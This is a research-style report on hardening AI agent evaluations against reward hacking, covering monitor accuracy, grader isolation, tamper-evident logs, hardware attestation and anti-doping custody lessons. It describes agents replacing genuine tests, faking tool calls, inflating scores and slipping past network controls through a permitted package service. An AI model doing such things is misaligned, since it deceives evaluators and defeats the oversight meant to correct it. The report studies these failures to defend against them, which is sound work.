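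Reading the files in advance does find many other routes. Across five attempts combined, BenchShield identified the full chain of failures for 77% to 100% of known attacks, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23% to 94% for BenchJack. A single BenchShield attempt on Terminal-Bench 3 found 66% of these chains on average. The comparison favours BenchShield because the researchers turned off BenchJack's exploit-writing stage and translated its findings into BenchShield's categories.

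### How often the verdicts were right

To test the verdicts, Zheng and colleagues chose 60 tasks in which reading the files could not settle what the agent had done. They planned three runs of each: the task's reference solution, an honest attempt on an exposed version, and a replay of a known exploit. They could not construct or start 36 of the 180 combinations, which left 144 runs, or "cells":

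| Type of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no exposure | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Honest, exposed task | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 | 60 |

BenchShield reached a verdict other than Inconclusive in 126 of 144 runs (87.5%), and 121 of those verdicts were correct (96% of the verdicts and 84% of all runs). It marked none of the 60 exploit runs as Checked, but with so few runs, the true rate of such errors could still be about 5%.

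BenchShield wrongly labelled 3 of the 84 honest runs (3.6%) as AgentViolation. Exploits made up 42% of the runs in this experiment. If only 1% of runs in an ordinary evaluation involved cheating and BenchShield's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 83 of 10,000 runs and falsely flag about 354, so roughly four in five flags would be wrong.

This calculation is rough because three cases are too few to establish the false-accusation rate precisely. All three occurred on exposed tasks, so the rate would probably be lower in a benchmark with fewer exposed tasks. Evaluators should still review a run marked AgentViolation before invalidating its score.

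The test cases were also relatively controlled. The exploits replayed attacks that annotators had already identified, and the honest agents on exposed tasks received guidance based on the reference solution. Neither condition holds when an evaluator tests a new model.

The structural checks take less than two minutes and need no language model, so an evaluator could apply them to every run. The full process, including the language-model auditors, costs $5 to $10 per run.

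### What transcripts leave out

For comparison, Zheng and colleagues gave a language model only the task, the agent's transcript and the score. It correctly classified about 36% of a separate sample of runs, missing 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagging 62.5% of the honest runs.

A coin toss would be right half the time, so missing information alone can't explain this result. The model may have applied a different standard from the annotators'. Because the sample also differed from the 144 runs above, the gap between 36% and 96% does not measure how much the host's records help.

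Other monitors have done much better with transcripts. Bercovich and colleagues tested a judge on their prompted hacks. Even without the agents' reasoning, it would rate a random hack as more suspicious than a random legitimate solution 92% of the time.

The stronger evidence against relying on transcripts comes from cases where the transcript lacked the deciding fact. In the BenchShield study, some agents tried to exploit a workspace feature that the grader ignored. The transcripts showed the attempts, but annotators needed the grader's output and the score records to establish that the attempts had no effect. A transcript can also be false, as the faked tool calls of July 2026 showed.

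BenchShield partly shares this problem. Its recorder can't observe the agent's commands inside the container, so it reconstructs them from the tool calls that the agent software reports. A faked tool call could therefore mislead it about what the agent did, although BenchShield's records of what reached the grader and where the score came from provide a separate check. The recorder can also miss some low-level network connections.

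More evidence helps only if the monitor can interpret it. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested this with an artificial task in which agents matched orders to delivery records. An agent could inflate its score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them as complete. Two simple rules applied to the host's log caught all 14 attempts, with one false alarm among 35 honest failures. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine, also with one false alarm.

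Kezendirane then tried an exploit that the rules did not cover, in which the agent added extra orders to raise the percentage completed. The rules and Gemini both missed all 25 cases, even though Gemini usually described what the agent had done and its prompt defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. A smaller Llama model flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest runs, but every explanation it gave described an action that had not happened. When Kezendirane also gave the Llama model a structured list of changes, it wrongly flagged 15 of the honest runs.

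The experiment used small agents and one task, but it illustrates the difficulty with I7. Fixed rules work well for known violations, but recognizing unfamiliar ones requires judging what the agent's action meant. BenchShield's auditors can sometimes make that judgment. In one robotics task, an agent had to write a program to generate a robot's movements. The program it wrote also changed the simulated robot's physical properties when the grader ran it, which made almost any movement acceptable. The structural checks found nothing wrong while the agent worked, because it wrote only to files it was allowed to edit. An auditor identified the violation from the program's contents and editing history.

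### Why 69% is not the rate of cheating

Zheng and colleagues compared safeguards using 456 public runs, which annotators labelled after the fact. They found reward hacking in 314 of them (69%). The paper cites this figure as confirmation of the scale of the problem, but it is not an estimate of how often agents cheat.

The researchers selected these 456 runs from a much larger pool. They labelled only 55 of 23,648 SkillsBench runs, and 48 of the 55 contained reward hacking. Another 383 of the 456 came from maintainers' checks on Terminal-Bench 3 tasks. Terminal-Bench deliberately includes cheating agents in its task reviews, and the collection mixes prompted and unprompted exploits. Nobody labelled all the remaining runs, so the collection can't provide an overall rate of reward hacking.

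It is more useful as a catalogue of how attacks work. The 314 runs contained 419 distinct attacks, or "episodes". Agents usually did some legitimate work first, and the median attack began 60% of the way through the run, so checking only the initial environment or the final answer could miss it.

### What each isolation measure removes

Zheng and colleagues next asked which of these attacks each common isolation measure would have prevented on its own. They examined 178 task packages, the sets of files that define the tasks. They counted a measure as protecting a package against one kind of failure only if it blocked every recorded attack of that kind.

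| Measure used alone | Exposed packages it protects on I1–I4 | Effect on I5 and I7 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environment for the grader | 82–95% | None |
| Grader files hidden until grading | Most of the I1 benefit of a separate environment | None |
| Agent runs without administrator rights | About half on I1 and I2 | None |
| Read-only task files | About a third on I2; only narrows the routes on I3 and I4 | None |
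| System-call and privilege hardening | About 2% | None |
| Blocked outbound network access | About 2% | None |

A separate grader environment was also the only measure that removed any failures of I6. Using a fresh environment for each run and limiting computing resources removed none of the recorded attacks.

The formal model and the measurements sometimes differ. In the model, a separate grader blocks I3 completely, but the measured block rate is below 100%. The model treats a declared file as a single object, so it can't represent an attack hidden inside a permitted file, as in the proof task.

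I5 and I7 did not change because they depend on how the grader interprets a result. The obvious remedy for I5 is to count every crash, timeout and unreadable result as a failure. Thaman included this rule in a group of grader protections, along with strict output formats and protected files. That group reduced exploits by 41.5% on its own, restricted file access by 36.9%, and the full set of measures by 87.7%. I7 usually requires better tests or a review of how the agent got its result.

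The zero for I5 also needs careful interpretation because in 21 episodes, the agent first gained control of something that belonged to the grader (I2) and then got a failure accepted as a pass (I5). Isolation might have stopped some of these attacks at the first step, but another agent could still have exploited the faulty error handling.

Separating the grader from the agent's environment limits what a benchmark can test. In Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, a separate grader can inspect only the files it receives, not the programs still running in the agent's environment. If the task is to set up a working server, the benchmark would therefore need another way to check the result.

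### When the agent looks for another route

The 82–95% estimate comes from recorded attacks. The researchers worked out which ones each measure would have blocked, but did not rerun the agents to see whether they would find another way. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* supplies this kind of test. Its researchers moved the grader into a separate environment for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and instructed Claude Opus 5 to cheat. They then repaired the graders through repeated rounds of attack. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded:

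| What Opus 5 knew | Original setup | Separate grader | Separate grader after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 87% | 47% | 18% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 100% | 27% | 7% |
| The grader's code | 100% | 99% | 72% |

Separation alone worked well against documented exploits, but gave almost no protection when the agent could read the grader's code, which is often public.

The result was weak partly because the agents could send so much across the boundary. The initial handoff was deliberately broad and typically included the whole working folder. In one software-repair task, this meant the agent's own tests could replace the genuine ones, even though the grader ran in a fresh container. The repair process narrowed the handoff to the one file the agent needed to change.

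Across all 102 tasks, when the researchers kept the original list of transferred files but allowed other repairs, 87% of individual attacks by an agent that knew the grader's code succeeded. When they also allowed repairs that narrowed the list, 63% succeeded. The rate of legitimate success barely changed, from 93% in the original setup to 91% after the full repairs.

A theoretical paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), had already predicted that sufficiently capable agents would find ways around most attempts to isolate or encrypt the reward process. It proposed designing agents so that tampering would not help them achieve their goals. An outside evaluator can't redesign the model under test, so it still needs stronger boundaries, even if they don't work indefinitely.

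### Why network blocking matters more than 2%

Network blocking had a small measured effect because most attacks in the BenchShield collection were local. Agents that can reach the answers or the grader inside their own environment have little reason to search elsewhere. The scoring rule also gives network blocking no credit when a package has both a local and an online route to the same kind of failure.

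The Terminal-Bench maintainers reported that finding solutions on the internet was the most common loophole on version 2.0. Version 3.0 still allows internet access but tells agents not to look for solutions, an instruction its maintainers describe as surprisingly effective. If the data-matching run used the standard instructions, that instruction did not stop the agent. A network block would have stopped it.

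The July 2026 incident depended on network access. OpenAI reports that its outbound controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet, but the agent then reached it by exploiting the package service it was allowed to use. A network block has to cover indirect routes through permitted services as well as direct connections.

BenchShield's conditions also concern influence on the score, so they don't fully capture the value of containment. A safeguard that prevented an attack like the one on Hugging Face could be essential for security even if it removed very few false passes.

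## Records that reveal tampering: hash chains, transparency logs and attestation

BenchShield's verdicts, like any later review of an evaluation, depend on stored records of each run. An agent that breaks into the system holding those records could edit them, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule this out for the July 2026 message board. Cryptography can let anyone who holds a short value computed from the records beforehand detect such an edit, though it can't prevent one. Similar methods let an evaluator prove that it didn't change the answers or the grader after seeing the scores, and provide evidence of which software produced a result.

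### How a hash chain works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a collision, meaning two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash chain links the entries in a log by hashing each one together with the hash before it. If H is the hash function, mᵢ is entry number i, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, then:

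hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || mᵢ)

The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. To show the effect of an edit, we can replace the hash function with a toy rule that multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Suppose h₀ is 100 and an evaluator logs scores of 40, 0 and 85 on three tasks. Someone later changes the second score to 90.

| Entry | Original score | Original chain value | Score after the edit | Chain value after the edit |
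|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 740 | 40 | 740 |
| 2 | 0 | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| 3 | 85 | 345 | 85 | 975 |

The third score is the same in both versions, but its chain value differs because it depends on the second chain value. In a longer log, every later chain value would change too.

The toy rule is far too weak for real use, because a forger who also changed the third entry to 455 would bring the chain back to 345. With a real hash function, the forger would have to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Kao (2026) proves this in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*. If two different logs of the same length end in the same value, tracing both chains backwards must eventually reach a collision.

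### Why someone else must hold the latest value

Anyone can compute a hash, so a chain offers no protection against an attacker who controls the whole log. The attacker can change the second score and recompute everything after it, which produces a valid chain: 740, 270, 975. A computer can do this for a million short entries in about a second. Only someone who had kept the original final value, 345, would notice the change.

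The harness should therefore regularly send the latest chain value and the number of entries to a machine that the agent can't reach. Shorter intervals leave fewer past entries that the agent can rewrite undetected. If the last copy was sent at 14:00 and the agent takes over the log at 14:07, it can rewrite the entries from those seven minutes and everything that follows.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) discusses forward integrity, a guarantee that covers only what the log recorded before the attacker took over. This guarantee is suited to cases where an agent breaks into a log server partway through an evaluation. In July 2026, agents had used the main message board for several days before they regained administrator rights over the package service on July 13. If OpenAI had hash-chained the service's records and stored the latest hash elsewhere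 every hour, investigators could have checked whether anyone altered the earlier messages.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the latest value of a hash chain, a verifier must recompute every later step. Crosby and Wallach estimated that this might require 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events, while their own design needed 3 kilobytes. Their design uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains.

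Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, works in a similar way. Its specification, *RFC 9162* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, includes an example with seven entries, d0 to d6. The letters a to f stand for the hashes of d0 to d5, and j stands for the hash of d6. The tree combines these hashes as follows:

| Combined hash | Made from | Entries it covers |
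|---|---|---|
| g | a and b | d0 and d1 |
| h | c and d | d2 and d3 |
| i | e and f | d4 and d5 |
| k | g and h | d0 to d3 |
| l | i and j | d4 to d6 |
| Root | k and l | All seven |

An **inclusion proof** shows that a particular entry is in the log. For d3, the log server sends the hashes c, g and l. The checker hashes d3 to get d, then combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the root. If the result matches the root the checker already holds, d3 is in the log.

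Proving that an entry is in the log takes one hash for each level of the log's hash tree. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. An evaluator could therefore give a regulator one disputed transcript and its proof without releasing other transcripts that contain hidden answers.

A **consistency proof** shows that a newer version of the log has only added entries to an older one. Suppose an outsider saved the root, k, when the log had four entries. When the log reaches seven, the server sends l, and the outsider combines k with l to get the new root. If someone had altered any of the first four entries, the server would have to find a hash collision to supply an l that worked.

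Most consistency proofs are slightly longer. The proof from three entries to seven contains four hashes, c, d, g and l. The checker uses g and c to reproduce the old root and all four to compute the new one. A consistency proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries never needs more than 21 hashes.

### Split views and outside witnesses

A log server could show different people different versions of its history. For example, it could show a developer a log in which run 57 failed and a regulator one in which it passed. Each version would come with valid proofs, so neither reader would notice unless they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a split view defeats the auditing methods in their specification, which therefore treats each log as a trusted third party.

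Crosby and Wallach designed a log that requires no trust in the server. Everyone who adds an entry immediately passes the new signed root to outside auditors, who compare the roots they receive and demand proof from the server that the roots are consistent. Alternatively, the server can publish every root in one place where everyone sees the same value. At least one auditor must be honest, and checks must be frequent, because a server operator who knows nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

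A witness is an outside organisation that keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If four of five witnesses must sign, any two conflicting roots that readers accept must share at least three signers, so a split view would need at least three dishonest or compromised witnesses.

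Witnesses handle only hashes, so a government institute or a rival developer could act as a witness without seeing hidden tasks or private transcripts. But a witness's signature is not evidence that the log's contents are accurate, because the witness never reads them.

Witnesses from other organisations may be unnecessary if the evaluator is trusted, as in the threat model from earlier sections, and only its staff will use the results. They matter more when outsiders rely on the results, or when an agent might take over both the log server and the evaluator's backup.

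### Committing to the answers and grader before a run

Hashes can also fix the terms of an evaluation in advance. The evaluator generates a long random number called a salt, computes H(salt || file), and publishes the result before the run as a commitment to the file. Later the evaluator reveals the salt and the file, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. To substitute a different file, the evaluator would have to find a collision, which is a second input with the same hash.

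Without the salt, a model could find short answers by trial and error. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is A, B, C or D, the model could find it by hashing all four options. A random 32-byte salt makes this impractical.

Each answer needs its own salt. If all the answers shared one, revealing it to settle a dispute about a single question would expose the rest to guessing. The evaluator can put the commitments in a Merkle tree, publish only the root, and later open just the disputed answer. If the evaluator wants to reuse the benchmark, it can open the commitments privately to an auditor.

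The commitment should cover the answers, the grader's code, the container images, the prompts, the time limits, the number of attempts and the rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated. The choice of scoring rule greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an evaluator without a fixed rule could pick whichever figure it preferred after seeing them all.

An evaluator could still cheat by committing to ten answer keys and later revealing only the most convenient one. Publishing the commitments in a witnessed log, with an identifier for each evaluation, lets anyone reading the log see that there were nine others.

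A commitment also doesn't prove that the evaluator used the grader it committed to, or that the grader ran in a sound environment. In BenchJack's attack on SWE-bench Verified, the official test files would have matched their published hashes even though the test results were false.

### Attestation and trusted hardware

Attestation is signed evidence of which software ran on which machine. The evidence usually comes from hardware and normally relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or change. The hardware hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with the hash of the program they expected.

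Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied this to AI benchmarks. Their system is meant for a model developer that won't share its model's weights and an auditor that won't share its test data. An audit has four main steps:

1. The enclave starts, creates an encryption key and produces an attestation that covers both its software and the key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test code and data.
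3. The enclave runs the tests inside an inner sandbox, which keeps the model and the test code from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and outputs one overall result.
4. The enclave signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and publishes it in a transparency log.

A user can later ask for an attestation that the model answering their questions has the same hash as the one that passed the audit. Without this check, a developer could submit one model for testing and deploy another, which a protected grader can't prevent.

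The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they compressed to fit in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summarisation and toxic conversation.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
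| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and, by the paper's prices, about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 48). The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. The lower accuracy came mainly from compressing the model and limiting how much text it could process at once, rather than from attestation itself.

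Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclave support to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. The prototype would be far too slow for evaluating agents. At 1.84 tokens per second, a run of one million tokens would take more than six days, and many of the July 2026 transcripts were longer than one million tokens. An agent also uses tools, a sandbox and perhaps a package service. The evaluator would have to attest each of these separately or accept that the attestation doesn't cover them.

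Attestation identifies the software that the enclave loaded, but the software may still have flaws. If an agent exploits a bug in the grader during the run, the hash taken at the start doesn't change. An attested version of the original SWE-bench grader could therefore produce a false score with a valid signature.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on enclaves made by Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker places a device between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and in some cases the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. They could also use such keys to run AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs without the protection the attestation was supposed to guarantee.

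Someone with a stolen key can sign a false attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that researchers forged an attestation for Intel's system with nonsensical software measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products protect against, and Intel can't fix the underlying encryption with a software update.

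The attack needs physical access, so a model confined to software could not carry it out alone. It matters more when the machine belongs to the company whose model is under test, or to a cloud provider that company controls. Schnabl and colleagues meant their design to withstand attackers with physical access, among others, and named the Intel and AMD systems as alternatives to Amazon's. *TEE.fail* undermines that protection on both. An outside auditor who relies on attestation from a developer's own server therefore also needs evidence about who could open the server.

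Software attacks can also threaten enclaves, and a skilled agent might be able to carry them out. An attestation identifies the firmware version, so verifiers can reject versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on a manufacturer they trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also gives attackers more ways to steal the model's weights and the hidden test data, because breaking any one of the enclaves would expose both.

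### Weaknesses in signatures

Attestations and signed log roots also depend on digital signatures. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which specify newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

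Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had advised organisations to look for a list of older cryptographic methods in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concludes from the list that the very widely used signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred the alternatives that the new advice allows.

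The part of the list that Valsorda quotes covers signatures and key exchange methods but no hash functions. Hash chains, Merkle trees and salted commitments rely only on hashes, so nothing in the announcements suggests they are weaker. Someone who could forge an evaluator's signature could produce a false log root and backdate it, but anyone could still detect the forgery by comparing it with a witness's saved copy of the real root.

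Hidden test data may be at greater risk, because someone who recorded an auditor's upload might later decrypt the answers. This could happen with the prototype of Schnabl and colleagues if the 256-bit curve it used to set up encrypted channels is weak, though they note that a real system could use post-quantum methods. An evaluator building a new system has little reason to wait for the disagreement to be settled, since Valsorda recommends moving to the post-quantum standards for both signatures and key exchange.

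### Unaltered, true and complete records

Even with honest witnesses, sound hardware and strong signatures, a log can be misleading. Three properties are easy to confuse:

| Property | Meaning | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since the harness wrote it | A hash chain or Merkle tree, with outside copies of its latest value |
| Truth | The record was correct when the harness wrote it | A separate record of the same event from a source beyond the agent's control |
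| Completeness | The record leaves nothing out | An independent count of runs and events |

Crosby and Wallach say that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log. Their guarantee covers an entry only after it has been added. A hash chain would therefore have preserved the faked tool outputs of July 2026 unchanged. It might also have made them more convincing, because a reviewer could mistake a valid chain for evidence that the outputs were real.

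An agent usually has wide control over its sandbox, so a reviewer should treat anything the sandbox returns as the agent's own account. Recorders outside the sandbox provide better evidence. The host can record which programs started, a network gateway can record connections, and the server the agent is supposed to attack can record the requests it receives. If a transcript shows a successful attack at 14:02 but the server recorded no connection at that time, the transcript is probably false. Each log entry should identify the recorder that produced it, so reviewers can distinguish the host's records from the sandbox's.

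The keys that sign these records must also stay outside the sandbox, because an agent that obtains one can sign false records. A recorder outside the sandbox may also be compromised. After an agent took control of its live target on July 19, for example, it could have falsified the target's log. If the target had been sending its entries to another machine as it made them, reviewers could still have relied on the entries from before the takeover.

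Detecting omissions requires a different check. The evaluator can number the planned runs and commit to the list before starting. Every number must then have a transcript or a recorded failure. The harness could also keep a signed receipt for every transcript it submits, as in Certificate Transparency. When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, and anyone holding the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. Laurie and colleagues treat failure to provide one as evidence that the log is misbehaving.

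Receipts can't reveal a run or tool call that the harness never submitted to the log. To detect these, the evaluator needs a separate count, such as the number of requests the model's provider handled. If the provider handled 31,200 requests during an evaluation and the transcripts account for only 30,950, the evaluator can look for lost files, failed connections or unreported runs that might explain the missing 250. But if an agent sends its extra requests through someone else's account, the original provider's count will match the transcripts and the evaluator won't notice the omission.

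## What anti-doping laboratories learned about custody and sabotage

Hashes can show that someone altered a digital record, but they can't stop the people who run a test from recording something false. Anti-doping authorities have dealt with the physical version of this problem for decades. A urine sample is good evidence only if it came from the right athlete and nobody changed it on the way to the laboratory. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the anti-doping rules for most international sport, has detailed safeguards against tampering by athletes, but in the worst known failures officials and laboratory staff did the tampering.

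### The rules in December 2026 and after

Three documents govern a doping test. The World Anti-Doping Code defines violations and how to prove them, a testing standard covers collecting samples, and a laboratory standard covers analysing them. WADA approved a new Code and new standards in December 2025, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia, the country's anti-doping agency. The current testing standard took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *Changes to blood sample collection waiting times from 1 April 2026*, a notice from the British agency UKAD.

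| Subject | In force in December 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations and proof | 2021 Code | 2027 Code |
| Collecting samples | Testing and investigations standard, 2026 edition | Testing standard, 2027 edition |
| Analysing samples | Laboratory standard, 2021 edition | Laboratory standard, 2027 edition |

### One sample, from the athlete to the result

Under WADA's *International Standard for Testing and Investigations* (2022), which applied from January 2023 until the 2026 revision, athletes normally get no warning of a test. Once an officer tells an athlete about the test, an officer or chaperone keeps the athlete in sight until the session ends. The athlete must supply the first urine passed after being told, and an officer or chaperone watches them pass it.

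The urine goes into two bottles, A and B. Both carry a unique number and a tamper-evident seal, which the athlete and the officer check. The bottles are transparent and have a security feature that distinguishes them from counterfeits, but nothing on them identifies the athlete.

The officer writes down the bottle numbers, the time of sealing, and the urine's volume and specific gravity (its density relative to water). The athlete lists recent medicines, can record any complaint about the procedure, and signs the form. The laboratory receives the sample number, the sport and other details it needs for the analysis, but not the athlete's name.

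A separate custody record shows where the sample has been and who held it. If a sample goes missing or someone may have interfered with it in transit, the collectors check this record, and the authority that ordered the test considers whether to void the sample.

The laboratory then follows WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2021). Staff check the bottles on arrival for signs of tampering, numbers that don't match the paperwork, or an unusual difference in colour between the A and B samples. They also note any document that reveals the athlete's name. From then on, the laboratory keeps an internal custody record.

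Staff open the A bottle and screen a small portion of the urine. If the screening suggests a prohibited substance, they take a fresh portion and run a confirmation test. For substances prohibited only above a set level, they normally average three measurements. The B bottle stays sealed in a freezer.

If the A sample is positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to test the B sample, and the authorities can order the test even if the athlete doesn't want it. The athlete and up to two representatives may watch staff open the bottle. If none of them attends, an independent witness takes their place. The observers check its seal and number and sign a statement about them. If they refuse to sign because the seal looks wrong, the laboratory must stop and ask for instructions. If the B sample doesn't confirm the A result, the whole test counts as negative, and the laboratory must investigate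 the discrepancy.

Testing the B sample can reveal some mistakes in the first analysis, such as contamination of the portion taken from the A bottle. It would miss a substitution that affected both bottles, because the results would still match. The same laboratory normally tests both samples, so a fault in its methods could affect both results.

Observers examine the B seal only after a positive A result, which leaves another gap. If someone replaces a doped athlete's urine with clean urine, the A result is negative and nobody has a reason to call the observers.

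### Accreditation and hidden test samples

An anti-doping laboratory needs two accreditations. An accreditation body assesses it against ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. For its own accreditation, WADA also requires the laboratory to be administratively and operationally independent, carry at least $2 million of liability insurance, and normally analyse at least 3,000 samples a year to keep its staff in practice.

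WADA also checks laboratories by sending them samples whose contents it already knows. Each laboratory gets at least 15 blind samples and five double-blind samples a year. The laboratory knows that a blind sample is a test but doesn't know what it contains. A double-blind sample comes from an ordinary testing authority and looks like any athlete's sample, so the laboratory shouldn't know that it is a test.

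Some of these samples contain a prohibited substance and others contain none. WADA may also adulterate a sample, for example by diluting it or adding something that masks a drug. Laboratories have to use their routine methods and may not tune their instruments specially for the test. They may not discuss the contents of blind samples with one another before reporting their results. Only the double-blind samples test whether a laboratory follows these rules when it doesn't know that WADA is checking.

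Enough mistakes can cost a laboratory its accreditation. The following numbers of false results, if they have unrelated causes, can lead to suspension or to a ban on using particular tests:

| Type of error | In one round of test samples | In 12 months, including routine work |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2 | 3 |
| False negatives | 3 | 4 |
| Any combination of the two | No separate limit | 4 |

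WADA can suspend a laboratory for a single false positive if it has consequences for an athlete, and repeated errors of this kind lead to permanent loss of accreditation. It can also suspend a laboratory that loses its independence or refuses to cooperate with an inquiry. It can remove stored samples and have another laboratory reanalyse them, and in exceptional cases it can inspect without notice.

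These checks measure competence better than honesty. If a laboratory misses one positive in ten at random, and all five of its double-blind samples in a year contain a prohibited substance, the chance that it misses at least one is only 41% (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Deliberate fraud can be even harder to detect, because a laboratory that protects selected athletes can analyse everyone else's samples correctly, including WADA's.

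Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer who investigated Russian doping for WADA, concluded in *The Independent Person Reports* (2018) that Moscow's accredited laboratory operated "for the protection of doped Russian athletes".

### When the laboratory breaks a rule

Testers sometimes depart from the standards without fraud. Voiding a result for every departure could let athletes escape a sound finding because of a clerical error, but laboratories could ignore the standards if departures never mattered. WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021) deals with this by shifting the burden of proof back and forth.

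A hearing panel presumes that an accredited laboratory followed the laboratory standard in both its analysis and its custody of the sample. To overcome this presumption, the athlete must prove on the balance of probability that the laboratory departed from the standard, and must also show that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the positive result. The second requirement is less demanding, because the athlete doesn't have to prove that the departure did cause the result.

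If the athlete succeeds, the anti-doping organisation must prove to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction" that the departure did not cause the result. This standard is stricter than the balance of probability but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

For example, suppose the laboratory's custody record has a two-hour gap, and the athlete shows that staff could have confused two tubes during that time. The organisation would then have to rule out a mix-up, perhaps by showing that the B sample, which stayed sealed throughout, contained the same substance. If the gap had come after the laboratory finished its analysis, it couldn't have caused the result, and the burden of proof would have stayed with the athlete.

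Similar rules cover mistakes in collecting or handling a sample, and a failure to tell the athlete when the laboratory will open the B bottle. If the athlete wasn't told, the Code suggests that an organisation could meet its burden of proof by showing that an independent witness watched the opening and saw nothing irregular. A breach of an unrelated standard, such as the one on education, is not a defence.

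WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) keeps this arrangement. It adds a comment that, to overturn a result, an athlete who calls a breach "fundamental" must still show that it could reasonably have caused the finding.

The arrangement lets an accused athlete make the laboratory, which holds the relevant records, account for its conduct. But it depends on someone challenging the result, and an athlete has good reason to challenge a false positive but none to challenge a false negative.

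### How insiders defeated the sealed bottles at Sochi

Russia hosted the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and its own specialists ran much of the drug testing there. McLaren's investigation found that some Russian athletes had stored clean urine before the Games. During the Games, they passed on their sample numbers, which let the scheme's organisers find their anonymous bottles. Laboratory staff secretly passed those bottles to members of the Russian security service, who opened and returned them. The staff then replaced the urine with the stored clean urine and put the bottles back.

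The scheme needed cooperation at each point where a safeguard might have stopped it. The athletes gave up their anonymity. The people responsible for custody let the bottles leave the laboratory, and their records didn't show it. The bottles looked intact when they came back, and the negative results gave nobody a reason to examine the bottles more closely.

The fraud became public in 2016, after Grigory Rodchenkov, who had directed the Moscow laboratory, left Russia and described it to journalists. *Rodchenkov Affidavit* (Rodchenkov, 2017) lists other evidence that could corroborate his account, including stored samples, instrument data, the laboratory's database and the athletes' collection forms. Because Rodchenkov had taken part in the scheme, investigators needed evidence that did not depend on his word.

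Forensic specialists working for McLaren found scratches inside the bottle caps that were evidence of tampering. An ordinary visual check would miss these scratches, and finding them required magnification and knowing where to look.

The urine also contained evidence of the swaps. At collection, an officer had measured each sample's specific gravity and written it on the form. Stored urine from another day would usually have a different value, so the people making the swaps had to adjust it, sometimes with salt. The adjustment brought the value closer to the one on the form, but it left a chemical trace that drug tests would not detect.

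The Court of Arbitration for Sport, or CAS (2018), found that the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov's samples contained more salt than a human body could produce in urine. DNA analysis confirmed that the urine was Zubkov's, and nobody offered a plausible innocent explanation for the salt. The judges concluded that Zubkov had provided clean urine before the Games so that others could use it for the swap.

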